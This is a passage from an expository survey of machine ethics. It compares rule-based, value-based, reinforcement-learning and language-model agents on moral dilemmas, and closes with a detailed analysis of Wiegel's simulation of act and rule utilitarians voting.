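| Utilitarian, with breach −5 and correction +2 | Forbidden | Permitted |
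| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Forbidden | No verdict |

The utilitarian verdict depends on the numbers. The Pareto principle permits both options because each is better than the other in one respect. The doctrine of double effect forbids telling the insurer, regardless of the numbers, because the breach is the means of correcting the records. The doctrine gives no verdict on staying silent, since HERA treats refraining as having no direct consequences.

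The doctrine firmly rules out disclosure partly because of how the case is modelled. The breach and the correction are the same event, the insurer learning that the patient smokes. If a designer treated that event as a single consequence worth +3, disclosure would involve no bad means, and the doctrine would permit it.

Lindner and colleagues also let a robot learn the values. In a toy problem, the robot starts by assigning equal probability to the four combinations of people liking or disliking cakes and liking or disliking deaths. After it observes someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, the probability it assigns to the utilitarian principle permitting it to bake a cake rises from 50% to 80%. Learning the values would be harder in the doctor's case, because the patient and the insurer would praise different things.

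### Values and arguments

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) compares agents that follow rules, agents that calculate consequences and agents that reason from a ranking of values. He finds rules best for small, predictable systems, where the designer can remove the forbidden actions. A doctor's agent built this way could never disclose anything without consent, even if the patient were an airline pilot hiding epilepsy. Calculating consequences suits larger but still well-defined problems, such as chess.

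Bench-Capon recommends value-based agents for situations that designers cannot fully describe in advance, and presents them as a way to implement virtue ethics. The agent constructs arguments for and against each action based on the values that action would promote or demote. Arguments can attack each other, and the agent's ranking of values determines which ones it accepts.

In the doctor's case, one argument is that she should tell the insurer because this promotes honesty, and another is that she should not, because it demotes privacy. An agent that prefers privacy stays silent. So far the agent is only ranking values again, but other agents can contribute arguments. The patient might promise to correct the form himself, or the insurer might explain that smoking makes no difference to this policy. Either argument could change the decision without changing the order of values. Bench-Capon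 recognises that accepting arguments from others also exposes the agent to lies and threats.

He suggests testing an agent's preferences against the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety up to self-fulfilment. An agent is selfish if it puts its own higher needs before another's more basic ones. The test works well for his main example, in which an ant with surplus food must choose between feasting and feeding a hungry grasshopper. It is less useful for the doctor, because her conflict is between the patient's interests and the insurer's, and her own needs hardly matter.

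Value-based agents do have an advantage in explaining their decisions. People can criticise a reason like "I put the patient's privacy before the insurer's money", but they learn much less from "I obeyed my rules" or "I maximised expected utility".

### How much computation a moral decision needs

Explicit weighing can also take too long. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Someone who picks every ingredient they like needs only one check per ingredient. But ingredients that are delicious separately, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, can be disgusting together, so to be sure of finding the best salad, the person has to compare every combination. With n ingredients, there are 2^n − 1 combinations. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion, which would take 34 years to compare at one per second. At a billion per second,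 fifty ingredients would take 13 days and sixty about 37 years (the paper mistakenly says 37 billion).

Medical facts can combine in a similar way. A postcode, a date of birth and a diagnosis may each be harmless alone but identify a patient together. Because the agent has to consider combinations, deciding which of thirty facts to release would involve over a billion possible disclosures.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as its square or cube. Stenseke shows that the salad problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that no method can solve all cases of such a problem quickly.

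Stenseke finds similar obstacles in all three main approaches to ethics. An agent that calculates consequences has to compare combinations of actions and predict events it can only partly observe. An agent that follows rules may have to derive conclusions in a demanding logic, and an agent that learns virtues needs enough examples and time. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

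This conclusion is about machines that always find the best answer, even in the worst cases, so it does not make every moral decision hard. The doctor has only a few options, and a computer could compare them almost instantly once someone supplied the values. Stenseke's results matter more for an agent that must consider long sequences of actions or many combinations, and even then an approximate answer may be good enough.

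Time limits make the compromise harder. Stenseke's example is a self-driving ambulance, which needs to decide well and quickly. Choosing the highest-ranked plan takes a single pass through the plans that apply, whereas a meta-level plan that searches for the best outcome may not finish in time. A designer could have the agent carry out its highest-ranked plan if it hasn't found a better one by the deadline. Some later BDI systems deal with parts of this problem. N-Jason schedules intentions by deadline and priority, according to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes ν-BDI, a design with more emphasis on efficient reasoning than BOID.

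Bench-Capon recommends a similar division of labour, based on the philosopher R. M. Hare's early work. Moral rules store the results of earlier reasoning and are useful when there is little time. In unfamiliar or critical situations, an agent should reason from first principles if it can. But emergencies are often unfamiliar, critical and urgent at once, so an agent may have to rely on its ranking in the very situations nobody designed that ranking for.

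## Training moral behaviour instead of writing rules

For every agent described so far, somebody had to write down its duties and usually rank them by priority. The alternative is to let an agent try different actions and reward it when it behaves well.

In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It repeats this thousands of times and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the highest total reward. Researchers call its way of choosing actions a policy. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps is worth 8.1 now. The designer specifies what earns a reward, not what the agent should do, so a designer who wants a moral agent has to express morality as a number.

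### Two theories in one game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) gives the players 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the other gets none. A selfish agent, rewarded only for its own points, does better by defecting whatever the other player does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

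A utilitarian agent's reward is the sum of both players' points. A deontological agent loses 3 points whenever it breaks a norm by defecting against a player who cooperated last time, and otherwise gets 0.

| Agent's move | Other player's move | Points (agent, other) | Utilitarian reward | Deontological reward if the other cooperated last time | Deontological reward if the other defected last time |
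|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent gains 2 by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The deontological agent should cooperate with a player who cooperated last time, but after the other player defects, its reward is the same for either move.

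The rewards also require different information. The utilitarian agent has to know how many points the other player received, while the deontological agent only has to remember one move. Tennant and colleagues think this makes norms easier to use where an agent cannot observe how its actions affect others.

### Moral learners against selfish ones

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) first tried such rewards on simple learning programs. Besides selfish, utilitarian and deontological agents, they built a kind agent, which is rewarded whenever it cooperates, one rewarded for equality, and one rewarded for a mix of kindness and equality. Each type played every type, including its own, for 10,000 rounds, and they repeated each pairing 100 times. The payoffs differed slightly from those above, with a lone cooperator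 getting 1 point and two defectors getting 2 each.

The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated with each other, and the selfish agent exploited all four in every run. The selfish agent cooperated more in games that gave it less reason to defect. In the stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperator brings no gain, it reached mutual cooperation with most of the moral agents in over 55% of runs.

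The equality agent did surprisingly badly at producing equality. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between the players' points divided by their total. The reward is 1 if both cooperate and get 3 points each, 0.4 if one defects and gets 4 while the other gets 1, and 1 if both defect and get 2 each. Mutual defection therefore earns the agent the same reward as mutual cooperation, and two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs. Equality agents also sometimes exploited the cooperative agents, although Tennant and colleagues found that this stopped with much longer training.

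The deontological agent's norm allows it to defect against a defector, so following the norm doesn't explain why the agent gets exploited. The agents use Q-learning, so they store an estimated value for each move in each state. All the estimates start at 0, and after each move the program adjusts one of them slightly towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. In this experiment the penalty was 5 and the learning rate 0.01, so the first time the agent defects against a cooperator, its estimate for that move falls to −0.05. After the other player has defected, however, both moves earn 0 and lead to states where a move worth 0 is available, so their estimates stay at 0.

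The agent has learned nothing that favours cooperating with a selfish player. It probably cooperates because of how the program breaks ties, rather than because of deontology. A later paper, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), studies mixed populations of moral and selfish learners and finds that some moral types can steer selfish ones towards cooperation.

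### Fine-tuning a language model

In 2025, the same researchers used these rewards to fine-tune (further train) Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. In each round, the model received a table of payoffs and both players' last moves, and answered "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). It lost 6 points for an answer in any other form. The prompt never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model could not just repeat what it had already learned about the game.

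In the prompt, the model was also told not to explain its reasoning and asked which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points". The moral rewards therefore trained the model to act against a selfish instruction.

Training lasted 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged their results over five runs. In the main experiment, the opponent played Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's previous move:

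- With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect.
- With the deontological reward, it almost never defected against a cooperator, and it came to prefer cooperation generally.
- With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate.
- With its own points as the reward, minus the deontological penalty, it cooperated about half the time but still avoided defecting against a cooperator.

The selfish result is odd because a far-sighted selfish player would cooperate with Tit-for-Tat. Over ten rounds, always cooperating earns 30 points, while always defecting earns 13 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). The training seems to have taught the model to maximise only the immediate reward, so the comparison is between moral agents and a short-sighted selfish one.

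Tennant and colleagues also trained models with selfish rewards for 500 episodes and then with moral rewards for another 500. These models cooperated less during training than those given moral rewards from the start, but played similarly in the final tests. This suggests that moral training might correct a model that has already learned bad behaviour.

The tests used four other games, new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The deontological models almost always kept to their norm. The utilitarian models cooperated regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where the players could achieve the highest total only by defecting. In the training game, cooperating also maximised the total, and the models had apparently learned the simpler rule of always cooperating. Because an agent that always cooperates never betrays a cooperator, the utilitarian models also did as well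 as the deontological ones by the deontological standard, and that score alone could not distinguish the two.

The models also appeared to have learned about particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the models could not adapt. They also tended to repeat their trained pattern of choices when unrelated prompts used the same words but had no payoffs.

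*Pedagogical Games* reports broader transfer, from purely numerical games to unrelated interactive environments. Fine-tuning a model with moral rewards on the games reduced its harmful actions in those environments by up to 35%, but only when the training used repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and when the games were suitably complex for the model. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect, which suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may be a poor game to train on.

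### Can a reward represent a duty?

Reward-based training also faces a philosophical objection. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, Dargasz (2025) argues that such training commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. The training represents morality as numbers attached to changes in the world, and the agent tries to get the highest total. Some philosophers think any moral theory can be rewritten in consequentialist terms, but others deny it.

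An agent trained with the deontological reward still weighs the penalty against the points it could gain. The reward seems to be a counterexample because the penalty depends on what the other player did earlier and not on the result of the move. The model that earns its own points minus a penalty of 3 keeps to the norm because betraying a cooperator gains it only 1 point in the original game. If the betrayal gained it 5 points, the same reward would favour breaking the norm. As with the mortgage agent's desire for privacy, a higher number would change the behaviour without representing the duty.

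A purely deontological reward, which gives the agent no points for breaking the norm, avoids this problem but not a related one. Suppose that breaking the norm now would prevent the agent from breaking it in each of the next two rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 3 for a violation now, and 2.7 and 2.43 for the two later ones, so the agent maximises its reward by breaking the norm now. Many deontologists would reject this reasoning because they think a duty is a limit on what people may do, not a goal of minimising wrongdoing.

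Dargasz also objects on practical grounds that when two duties conflict, the agent's choice depends on how the numbers happen to add up, so nobody directly controls which duty comes first.

### A reasoning unit that limits the learner

One remedy is to use a logical component to determine what the agent ought to do, and learning only to carry it out. An earlier design by Emery Neufeld and colleagues puts a "normative supervisor" between a learner and its environment. The supervisor uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to block actions that break the rules. Dargasz objects that this commits the designer to deontology instead, and proposes an agent that works with reasons, which people can weigh without first agreeing on a moral theory.

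Her agent has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge in a simulated world of 7 by 7 squares. Somebody may be standing on the bridge, where the agent could knock them into the river, and somebody else may fall in and need rescuing. The reasoning unit uses Horty's system of default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. The agent has two rules to learn:

- If somebody is on the bridge, do not push them off.
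- If somebody is in the water, rescue them.

At each step, the agent works as follows:

1. The simulation tells it which morally relevant facts hold.
2. The reasoning unit finds the rules that apply and checks whether any action complies with all of them.
3. If none does, the higher-ranked rule wins. If the rules have no ranking, the agent picks one at random.
4. If the agent has a duty to rescue somebody, a neural network trained for rescues takes control.
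5. Otherwise, a network trained for deliveries chooses the action. If somebody is on the bridge, a filter removes any move that another network considers likely to push them off.

The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge". If the agent ignores a drowning person, for example, the judge tells it which duty it neglected and which fact gave rise to that duty. The agent adds a rule linking the two if it doesn't already have one, and ranks that rule above the ones it acted on. A person could be the judge, but the experiments used a program, which taught the agent to put rescuing first.

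For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent on one reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing. She used a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that calculates how much weight the moral part needs so that the best policy always puts morality first. (She reports a minimum weight of 3.56 but says she trained the agent with 3.45, which may be a slip.) She tested each agent on 1,000 episodes:

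| | Reason-based agent | Single-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both agents rescued everyone who needed it, so the difference in their number of rescues is less important than it looks. The single-reward agent had learned where a person would fall in and waited there before making its delivery, while the reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anybody fell.

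The 44 people pushed off the bridge are more serious. They correspond to the 44 conflicts the reason-based agent detected, so it was following its ranking correctly. But the single-reward agent had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the swimmer in time. The reason-based agent could not consider this, because only the move chosen by its rescue network counts as fulfilling the duty to rescue. It therefore treats waiting as a breach and detects a conflict where a sensible person would see none. A duty to rescue people in time, instead of as fast as possible, might have prevented all 44 cases.

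Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge did not know how long a swimmer could stay afloat or whether a collision would really push somebody in. To test this, she made both uncertain and started the agent in the dilemma 1,000 times. With a 50% chance of pushing somebody in and a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 successful rescues and pushed 456 people in. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it made only 413 successful rescues and pushed 450 people in. It kept hurrying because its ranking does not depend on the odds. She acknowledges that people might object to the ranking because of such results.

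The reason-based agent was easier to change. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, both agents usually failed to rescue people. The reason-based agent succeeded in 99 of 396 episodes and the single-reward agent in 61 of 791. To repair the reason-based agent, she retrained only its rescue network, but for the single-reward agent she had to calculate a new weight and retrain the whole agent.

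The design partly answers the objection about consequentialism. Rewards still train the networks, but none of them sets how much of one duty can be traded for another, and anyone can read the ranking and correct it. However, what the networks learn can differ from what the person who wrote a duty meant. Under the judge's version of the duty, not pushing people meant staying off the bridge while somebody was on it. The network had received penalties only for collisions, so it stepped onto the bridge and stopped just short of the person.

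### Putting norms in order

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps ranked norms but uses them to judge learners of any kind. The benchmark contains 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem. The agent has to reach a goal while trolleys run towards people, animals or robots, and it can pull levers or push somebody onto the track.

Each norm prescribes or prohibits something and has a "force", which determines its rank. The ranked list is called a "morality chain". An agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for each norm, and its overall score is the weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm's weight is 1 plus the sum of the weights below it, all divided by a small number such as 0.01. With two norms, the higher one has a weight of (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200.

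In one scenario, five people will die if the agent does nothing. It can divert the trolley so that three die, or push one person in front of it so that only that person dies. The norms are to avoid causing harm by pushing and to minimise deaths. Applying the formula to each option gives these scores:

| Option | Avoids pushing | Minimises deaths | Overall, if avoiding pushing comes first | Overall, if minimising deaths comes first |
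|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The formula puts the options in the right order, but the overall score can be misleading. If the norm against pushing ranks first, an agent that lets five people die scores 0.995, only 0.002 less than one that saves two of them. Users of the benchmark therefore also need the score for each norm.

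The ranking is also less strict than it seems, because it becomes a weighted sum. A 0.4% risk of pushing somebody carries an expected penalty of 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point available for the lower norm. Rosen and colleagues intend differences this small to count as insignificant, but somebody who believed in an absolute prohibition would disagree.

They tested an agent that acts at random and four learners based on standard methods. One learned only from the reward for completing the task, which was 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step and −100 if the agent itself came to harm. Another, the shaped agent, had a penalty for breaking norms subtracted from that reward. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, come from research on safe reinforcement learning and try to maximise the task reward while keeping the moral cost below a limit. These are some of the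 average scores:

| Scenario and top priority | Random | Task reward only | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever only; minimise human deaths | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Seven-switch version; minimise human deaths | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Push or lever; avoid personal harm | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice; avoid personal harm | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

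The shaped agent had the highest score in all 14 combinations of scenario and morality chain that Rosen and colleagues report. The random agent beat the task-only learner in 12 combinations and PPO-Lagrangian in 13. An agent that learns to reach its goal efficiently can therefore score lower than one that acts at random, and adding a moral constraint does not necessarily help.

Rosen and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning often fails when norms conflict. Their results also weaken the case against single rewards, since the most successful agent combined the task and the norms in one reward. The comparison somewhat favours this agent, because its penalty uses the same weights as the final score, but the two safe learners had access to the same cost signal. A single reward can evidently reproduce a strict order of norms if the norms' weights differ enough. It cannot represent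 a dilemma between two equally strong norms, and neither can a morality chain, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Giving a language model a moral outlook

These grid worlds label everything that matters for the agent, such as a person in the water. A language-model agent, whose decisions come from a large language model, can work out such details from an ordinary description. Researchers have several ways of giving such an agent a moral outlook.

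The simplest method is to give the model an instruction. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) assigned models a moral persona and then gave them a standard questionnaire about moral values. The utilitarian prompt stated that the best actions produce the greatest good for the greatest number. The deontological prompt stated that an action's rightness depends on how well it follows norms, but did not specify any. The virtue ethics prompt told the model to act as a virtuous person would. Such instructions are quick to write and easy to vary, but the model has to supply nearly all of the theory, so two models with the same deontological persona could follow quite different norms.

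A model's behaviour also depends on the situation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had models play the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, sometimes with a moral context such as protecting privacy or reducing pollution, and sometimes with a risk that the agent would not survive. All the models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, perhaps partly because the public goods game gives credit for partial contributions. Moral behaviour also varied with the context and the threat to survival. An experimenter who changes a persona and the story around it at the same time will find it hard to tell which one changed the agent's behaviour.

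Researchers can fine-tune a moral outlook into a model using examples of the desired choices, as well as rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) generated such examples from a utility formula, with one parameter set to 0 for a "rational" agent and 0.5 for a "moral" one. After fairly little training, the moral version of GPT-4o invested 99% of the time in a trust game and always proposed an equal split when dividing money. The formula states the intended theory precisely, but the researchers warn that using so few and such similar examples may have introduced biases.

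*MoralReason* (2025) trains a model's reasoning as well as its choices, and tests whether the model applies the chosen moral framework to scenarios it has not seen. The only general instruction during the test is "You are a helpful assistant", so any moral outlook has to come from the training.

*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining pre-defined moral rewards with reward models learned from data. This could cover situations for which nobody has written a reward, but the learned part would still contain values that nobody has stated.

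### Connecting the model to explicit rules

The remaining option is to keep the moral rules outside the language model. Dargasz's agent already separates rules from neural networks, and the ethical reasoner of Benzmüller and colleagues could do the same. Both designs lack a way to get the morally relevant facts from ordinary language, which a language model could provide.

Wiegel's doctor shows how the parts might fit together. The insurer emails a question about the patient's knee, and the patient has consented to an answer about the knee only:

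1. The language model reads the email and the file, and writes the facts in a fixed vocabulary: who is the patient's physician, who is asking, and what the consent covers.
2. It drafts a reply and lists each medical fact the reply would reveal.
3. A logic program checks the list against the rule that nobody may disclose a fact without consent for that fact and that recipient.
4. If the reply mentions smoking, the program rejects it and tells the model which rule it broke. The model writes another draft.

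In a BDI version, the model would enter the facts in JACK's beliefset, JACK would select a plan by its usual tests, and the model would write the message the plan requires. Either way, the experimenter still controls the rules, as with top-down agents.

The translation is the weak point. If the draft says that the patient "gets breathless on the stairs but has cut down to a packet a day", and the model lists breathlessness but omits smoking, the logic program will approve the message. The robot that mistakes one tube for another has the same problem, but here somebody can check the list against the draft.

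### What the experimenter no longer knows

A language model can recognise a veiled threat without the labels that Wiegel had to enter by hand, which removes much of the problem of giving an agent moral knowledge. But the experimenter can no longer be sure which moral theory the agent follows. Wiegel can find the plan that led his agent to break a promise, whereas a model with a utilitarian persona may break one because it calculated the consequences, misread the situation or fell back on something from its earlier training.

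There is evidence that this uncertainty matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that language-model agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It cites studies in which models changed their verdict on a moral dilemma when researchers repeated it or made superficial changes to its wording. Some of these studies date from 2023 and tested models that are now obsolete, but a 2025 study also found that rewording a dilemma made verdicts less stable.

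A model that gives inconsistent verdicts on dilemmas may still be able to apply a rule it has been given, just as a person may hesitate over the trolley problem and still reliably follow a hospital's policy on consent. The fine-tuning results are more relevant to stated norms, but they are mixed. Tennant and colleagues' models kept to a simple norm in new games, but those trained with a utilitarian reward failed when maximising the total payoff no longer meant cooperating.

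That failure also suggests how to test whether a model is following a theory. The test needs cases where the theory and its obvious substitutes recommend different actions, repeated several times and in different words. To find out what a theory requires, it is safer to leave the rules to a logic program and use the model only to describe the situation. A model that makes the whole decision is better suited to studying how far training can shape moral behaviour, because such a study measures the gap between the intended theory and the learned one.

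## Turning a moral theory into an experiment: act and rule utilitarians at the polls

The language models that Tennant and colleagues trained with a utilitarian reward learned to cooperate, but not to maximise the total payoff. Experimenters who write an agent's rules themselves know what the agent follows, but they still have to make sure that the rules express the theory. Wiegel describes a method with nine steps:

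1. Break the theory down into its assumptions, mechanisms and predictions.
2. Choose a concrete case to which the theory applies.
3. Translate the parts of the theory into an intermediate conceptual framework, such as game theory or the BDI model.
4. Translate the case into the same framework.
5. Program the elements of the framework.
6. Give them the values they have in the chosen case.
7. Run the experiment, and record the settings and results.
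8. Translate the results back into the terms of the theory.
9. Use them to confirm, revise or reject the theory.

His fullest example concerns a dispute among utilitarians. Act utilitarians judge each action by its own consequences, while rule utilitarians follow the rule that would have the best consequences if all of them followed it. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi argues that society does better with rule utilitarians, and illustrates this with a vote.

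### A vote with 1,000 supporters

A thousand people strongly favour a measure, and 800 others will vote against it. The measure passes with a simple majority of the votes cast, so the supporters need 801 votes. Voting is slightly inconvenient.

Suppose the supporters are act utilitarians. Each takes the others' choices as fixed and asks what one more vote would achieve. That vote changes the result only if exactly 800 other supporters vote. Harsanyi expects each supporter to consider this extremely unlikely and stay at home, so the measure fails, "possibly with disastrous consequences for their society".

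Rule utilitarians must all follow the same strategy, so they can choose only between everybody voting and nobody voting. Everybody voting is better, and the measure passes by 1,000 votes to 800.

Both kinds of supporter want to maximise social utility, W, which Wiegel formalises as the sum of everyone's utilities. They differ in what they treat as open to choice. With s for a strategy:

- An act utilitarian chooses the s that maximises W(s, everyone else's strategies).
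- A rule utilitarian chooses the s that maximises W(s, s, ..., s, the strategies of everyone who is not a rule utilitarian).

The first step thus yields two decision rules, a measure of success and a prediction that rule-utilitarian supporters will achieve more than act-utilitarian supporters.

### From the theory to a game

The vote can serve as the concrete case, but Harsanyi does not say how much the measure or the inconvenience matters to anyone. A program needs numbers, so Wiegel supplies these payoffs:

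| | The agent's side wins | The agent's side loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent votes | 40 | 0 |
| The agent does something else | 50 | 10 |

Winning is worth 40 to each agent on the winning side, and the time it takes to vote is worth 10.

A programmer could write separate code for votes, supporters and intentions, but the pieces might not fit together. For example, the code that predicts a victory for the agents might use a different definition of a majority from the code that declares the winner. An intermediate conceptual framework reduces this risk because its concepts already fit together, and they are closer to both moral theory and programming than those two fields are to each other.

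Wiegel starts from the BDI model. It represents what agents believe about each other and what they intend to do, but has no payoffs. Game theory has payoffs and strategies, but says less about how agents form beliefs. The experiment uses elements of both:

| In the theory | In the framework | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| A utilitarian | An agent with beliefs, a desire for utility and an intention | A software agent with a decision rule |
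| The vote | A game with two strategies | A component that counts votes and assigns payoffs |
| Knowledge of what others will do | A belief about the number of voters | An estimate based on other agents' answers |
| Social utility | The sum of the payoffs | The recorded scores |

The translation has to preserve functional equivalence, meaning that each programmed element plays the same role as the part of the theory it stands for. The experimenter should be able to point to the moral choice in the program, which here is the choice between voting and doing something else. A different framework might produce different results, so the choice of framework is an assumption.

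### What the theory leaves unsaid

At this point Wiegel found that he could not program the example. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians need to know how many people are on each side, how many votes they need, and that their fellow supporters follow the same decision rule. Harsanyi does not explain how they find this out.

The act utilitarians are in a worse position because each agent's choice depends on what the others will do, and their choices depend on its own. A philosopher can leave this circularity unresolved, but a program needs a starting value. Danielson's earlier agents had also stalled because they lacked a workable procedure.

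Wiegel went back to steps 2 to 4 and made two additions. Each agent now starts with a random intention to vote or stay at home. An inclination setting of 0.8, for example, gives it an 80% chance of initially intending to vote. Before the vote, the agents also meet in random groups, where they ask each other what kind of utilitarian they are and whether they intend to vote. Each agent assumes the whole electorate resembles its group, so one that finds 19 intending voters on its side in a group of 40 expects 38 in an electorate of 80.

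He compares this to members of parliament talking in the corridors before a vote, and argues that it requires weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's. Harsanyi mentions that act utilitarians might need "an expensive organisation effort" to coordinate, but does not say what the expense would be. In the program, the experimenter can vary the cost of asking questions, which only act utilitarians incur. Rule utilitarians join the conversations without this cost because they will vote regardless of what they hear.

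### Three ways to decide

The act utilitarians still need a rule for turning their estimates into decisions. Wiegel tries three. Let E be the number of other supporters an agent expects to vote, *a* the number of votes that makes a majority, and x and y the tolerance margins, which allow for mistakes in the estimate:

- Rule 1: vote only if E = *a* − 1, so that the agent's own vote completes the majority.
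- Rule 2: vote only if *a* − x < E < *a* + y.
- Rule 3: if E is within that range, keep the current intention, whether it is to vote or to stay at home. If E is higher, stay at home. If E is lower, vote.

He summarises the last rule as "do not change a winning intention, change a losing intention".

Rule 1 is supposed to be Harsanyi's, but it uses a different majority. Wiegel describes the decisive voter as number 901, which is a majority of all 1,800 eligible voters. Harsanyi requires only a majority of the votes cast, so 801 supporters are enough to beat 800 opponents. He says an act utilitarian should vote in only one situation, when it expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, but under Rule 1 the agent stays at home in that situation.

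The payoffs do not appear in any of the rules. They determine an agent's score after the vote, but an agent that stood to gain 4,000 from winning would decide the same way as one that stood to gain 40.

### What happened in the runs

Wiegel wrote the program in Java and ran it many times, changing one or two settings at a time. Act utilitarians who followed Rule 1 never won a vote, even when they were in the majority, as Harsanyi predicted. With Rule 2 they won some votes, and Rule 3 was the most successful. Wiegel was surprised that act utilitarians with a majority almost always won once the tolerance margin reached about 3.5.

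This threshold did not seem to depend on the size of the electorate, or on the size of the discussion groups as long as they were not too small. The scores did vary with group size, with groups containing an eighth or a half of the electorate doing clearly better than groups containing a quarter.

The initial inclination to vote mattered little. Act utilitarians using Rule 3 won even if none of them was inclined to vote at first, presumably because they all expected to lose and therefore decided to vote. They seem to be in more danger if they all intend to vote at first. Suppose an electorate of 80 includes 48 act utilitarians, the margin is 3.5, and they all intend to vote and each knows this. Each then expects 47 others to vote, which is above the upper limit of 44.5, so they all stay at home and lose. Imperfect information may protect them, since agents who have questioned only a sample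 will not all reach the same estimate.

Wiegel prints the details of two runs, each with six votes:

| | Larger run | Smaller run |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarians | 48 | 12 |
| Rule utilitarians | 32 | 8 |
| Act utilitarians' decision rule | Rule 3 | Rule 2 |
| Tolerance margin | 3.5 | About 5 |
| Size of discussion groups | 40 | 5 |
| Act utilitarians' mean score | 243 | 235 |
| Act utilitarians' highest and lowest scores | 288 and 228 | 248 and 228 |
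| Rule utilitarians' score | 0 | 0 |

The rule utilitarians scored nothing because they were in the minority and always voted. If they had been the majority, each would have scored 6 × 40 = 240. The act utilitarians scored slightly more than 240 in the larger run and slightly less in the smaller one.

In the smaller run, the margin was wide compared with the electorate. An act utilitarian stayed at home only if it expected no more than about six others to vote, so Rule 2 was close to "always vote". Wiegel acknowledges that a margin of half the electorate would turn Rule 2 into the rule utilitarians' strategy.

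### How many agents voted?

Wiegel does not report the number of votes cast, but anyone can work it out from the scores. For the larger run, the calculation is as follows:

1. The agents asked questions twice before each vote, at a cost of 1 each time. After a victory, an act utilitarian therefore kept 38 if it had voted and 48 if it had not.
2. The highest score, 288, is 6 × 48, and the lowest, 228, is 6 × 38. An agent could reach 288 only if its side won all six votes.
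3. Each time an agent stayed at home, it gained 10. The mean of 243 is 15 more than 228, so the average agent stayed at home 1.5 times in six votes, or a quarter of the time.
4. A quarter of 48 is 12. On average, 12 act utilitarians stayed at home and 36 voted, against 32 opponents.

Thirty-six votes to 32 is a victory if the winner needs a majority of the votes cast. But the agents' decision rule set the threshold at 41 votes, a majority of all 80. If they had needed 41, they could have won with at most seven of them staying at home, and the mean could not have exceeded 237.

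The smaller run has the same problem. If the act utilitarians had needed 11 votes out of 20, only one of the 12 could have stayed home each time, and the mean could not have exceeded 233. Wiegel reports 235. Unless both tables contain misprints, the agents and the vote count used different thresholds for a majority. An intermediate framework is supposed to prevent this kind of mismatch.

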